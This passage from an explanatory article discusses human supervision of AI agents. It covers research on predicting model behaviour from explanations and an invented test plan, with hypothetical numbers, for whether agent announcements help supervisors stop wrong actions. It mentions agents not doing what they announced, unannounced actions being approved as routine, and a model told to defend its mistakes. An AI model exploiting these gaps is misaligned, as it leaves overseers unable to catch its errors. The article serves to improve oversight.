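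The guarantee also doesn't cover what an intervention does to the run. The limit on needless interventions is the same whether the software stops the agent, hands the task to a stronger model or makes the agent choose another plan. The limit applies to whole runs, so a supervisor could stay within it and still stop the wrong action in a run that did need help. Replay could measure the effects of both the type of intervention and the choice of which action to stop.

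### Predicting an agent from its explanation

Researchers have also directly tested whether explanations help a reader predict what a model will do in a slightly different situation, a property called *counterfactual simulatability*. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to measure it for explanations in ordinary prose. In one of its examples, GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly was hard to find there too, but it said the opposite.

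Their main measure is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{predictions that match the model's answers}}{\text{questions where the explanation allows a prediction}}$$

Precision was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would be right about half the time. Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make the model easier to predict.

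A reader might have predicted some of those answers without any explanation. Later tests therefore ask for two predictions, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes as

$$\hat{y}^{(1)} = P(x, y, x_{\text{cf}}), \qquad \hat{y}^{(2)} = P(x, y, e, x_{\text{cf}})$$

The predictor $P$ makes two predictions from the original question $x$, the model's answer $y$ and the new question $x_{\text{cf}}$. The second prediction also uses the explanation $e$, so its improvement over the first measures what the explanation added.

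In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran this kind of test on explanations from three older models. Explanations improved a weaker model's predictions by 30 to 32 points on average and a stronger model's by 15 or 16. The stronger model gained less because it already predicted better without them. Some of the weaker model's gain may have come from guessing more often. Without explanations, it was right only 41% of the time on one type of yes-or-no question, probably because it sometimes declined to predict. Explanations also improved people's predictions.

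These experiments used questions and answers, so they don't show whether an agent's announcement helps people predict its actions, or whether the agent does what it announced. Developers could test both with the coding agent that cleans up old branches. Suppose it announces that it will delete local branches unchanged for three months. A supervisor could look at ten branches and predict which ones the agent will delete. Developers could then run the agent in a copy of the project and compare its log with both the prediction and the announcement.

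An agent could easily pass either comparison alone. If it announced only that it would "tidy the project", almost anything it did would match, but the supervisor couldn't predict which branches it would delete. An agent can also be predictable and wrong, and then its announcement is useful only if the supervisor stops the agent.

### A combined test

The test plan below is built from the methods described above, and all its numbers are invented. It measures whether announcements help supervisors make better decisions about unusual actions.

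1. Collect unusual actions from an agent working in a system that developers can restore, and replay each one several times to establish whether it turns out well.
2. Pair each correct action with a wrong one that looks much the same. For example, one might delete a branch whose work is already in the main code, and the other a branch whose work exists nowhere else.
3. Mix these with many ordinary actions, so that supervisors don't expect trouble. Show one group the actions alone and another group the actions with announcements, including some from a model instructed to defend its mistakes.
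4. Record each decision and how long it took. Then replay the run with and without each override to measure what the override cost or saved.
5. Search the agent's log for unusual actions that it did not announce.

Suppose each group judges 200 correct unusual actions and 200 wrong ones.

| | Action alone | Action with announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions stopped | 120 of 200 | 50 of 200 |
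| Wrong actions approved | 50 of 200 | 64 of 200 |
| Average time per decision | 20 seconds | 32 seconds |

In real use, wrong actions would be rarer. If 100 of every 1,000 unusual actions are wrong, announcements would reduce false alarms from 540 to 225 but increase wrong approvals from 25 to 32. The extra reading would take 12 seconds per action, or about 3.3 hours in total.

Now suppose the replays show that a false alarm wastes five minutes on average, because the agent usually finds another way to proceed. Preventing 315 of them saves about 26.3 hours, or 22.9 hours after subtracting the time spent on extra reading. Announcements are then worthwhile if each of the 7 additional wrong approvals sets work back by less than about 3.3 hours. That might hold when an agent tidies a folder with a backup, but not when it can delete a customer database.

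Unannounced surprises could change this result. Supervisors who get used to announcements may assume that an unannounced action is routine. If this leads them to approve five wrong actions they would otherwise have stopped, the number of additional wrong approvals rises from 7 to 12, and the break-even point falls to about 1.9 hours per wrong approval.

The test would also have to be larger than this. With 200 wrong actions per group, the true change behind the 7-point rise in wrong approvals could plausibly be anything from a 2-point fall to a 16-point rise. Each group would need to judge about 650 wrong actions for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point rise. Developers could reach that number by planting errors, but planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones agents make on their own.
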